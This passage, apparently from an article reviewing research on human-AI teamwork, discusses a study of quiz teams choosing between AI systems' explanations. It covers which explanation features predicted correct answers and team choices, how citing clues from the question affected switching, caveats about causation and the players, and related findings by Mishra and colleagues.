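The researchers fitted a separate logistic regression for each feature to estimate the probability that the AI's answer was right and, in a second analysis, which of two explanations a team would probably select. Understanding of the question predicted right answers with 76 per cent accuracy, and coherent reasoning with 72 per cent. Different features predicted teams' selections: the presence of quotation marks with 70 per cent accuracy, similarity in meaning to the question with 66 per cent and shared words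 with 63 per cent.

Players may therefore have judged explanations partly by how closely the wording resembled the question's, much as matching words misled some of González and colleagues' participants.

The accuracies for the two outcomes are not directly comparable. The AIs were right about 59 per cent of the time, so always predicting a right answer would be about 59 per cent accurate, whereas guessing which of two explanations a team would select should be right half the time. GPT-4o may also have been able to answer many of the questions itself, so its rating of how well an explanation showed an understanding of the question could partly reflect whether the answer was right, which the players could not use as a clue.

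Citing evidence from the question was the only feature near the top of both lists. It predicted right answers with 74 per cent accuracy. It probably predicted players' choices less accurately, because features rated by GPT-4o generally predicted those choices with 44 to 58 per cent accuracy, according to the paper.

One team's discussion shows how a citation could help players choose a correct answer over one given with higher confidence. Magicarp gave the same answer as the players with 95 per cent confidence, while the other AI gave a different answer with 80 per cent. A player said they trusted the second AI's citation more because it came from the question itself. The team switched to that AI's answer, which was right.

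Overall, teams abandoned wrong answers 12 per cent more often when explanations cited specific clues. The paper does not give the two rates behind this figure or state whether it is in percentage points. This result fits the researchers' account in *Can AI and People Play Nice?*, a University of Maryland magazine feature (Carroll, 2026), that some teams kept wrong answers because the AI had not made a logical case for its correct answer.

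The citations may not have caused the gain. Answers were more often right when their explanations cited clues, and teams may have switched to those answers because they recognised them. With only eight systems, players could also have used a feature such as quotation marks to identify a particular AI they had learned to trust. Researchers could separate these possibilities by randomly choosing whether to show the same AI answer with or without a citation.

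The players were also unusual. They averaged about three years of competitive experience, which may have made citations more useful to them, since a citation helps most when the reader can tell whether a clue supports the answer. Some may have known more about the study than ordinary contestants, since one name on the organisers' list of winners matches a co-author's and two match the names of question writers thanked in the paper.

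Mishra and colleagues assigned explanations at random, though they did not test citations specifically. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. They did not significantly change acceptance of wrong advice, which was 60.0 per cent without explanations and 62.3 per cent with them. People made more correct decisions with explanations, mainly because they accepted more advice from an AI that was right three times out of four, but they were no better at rejecting its errors.
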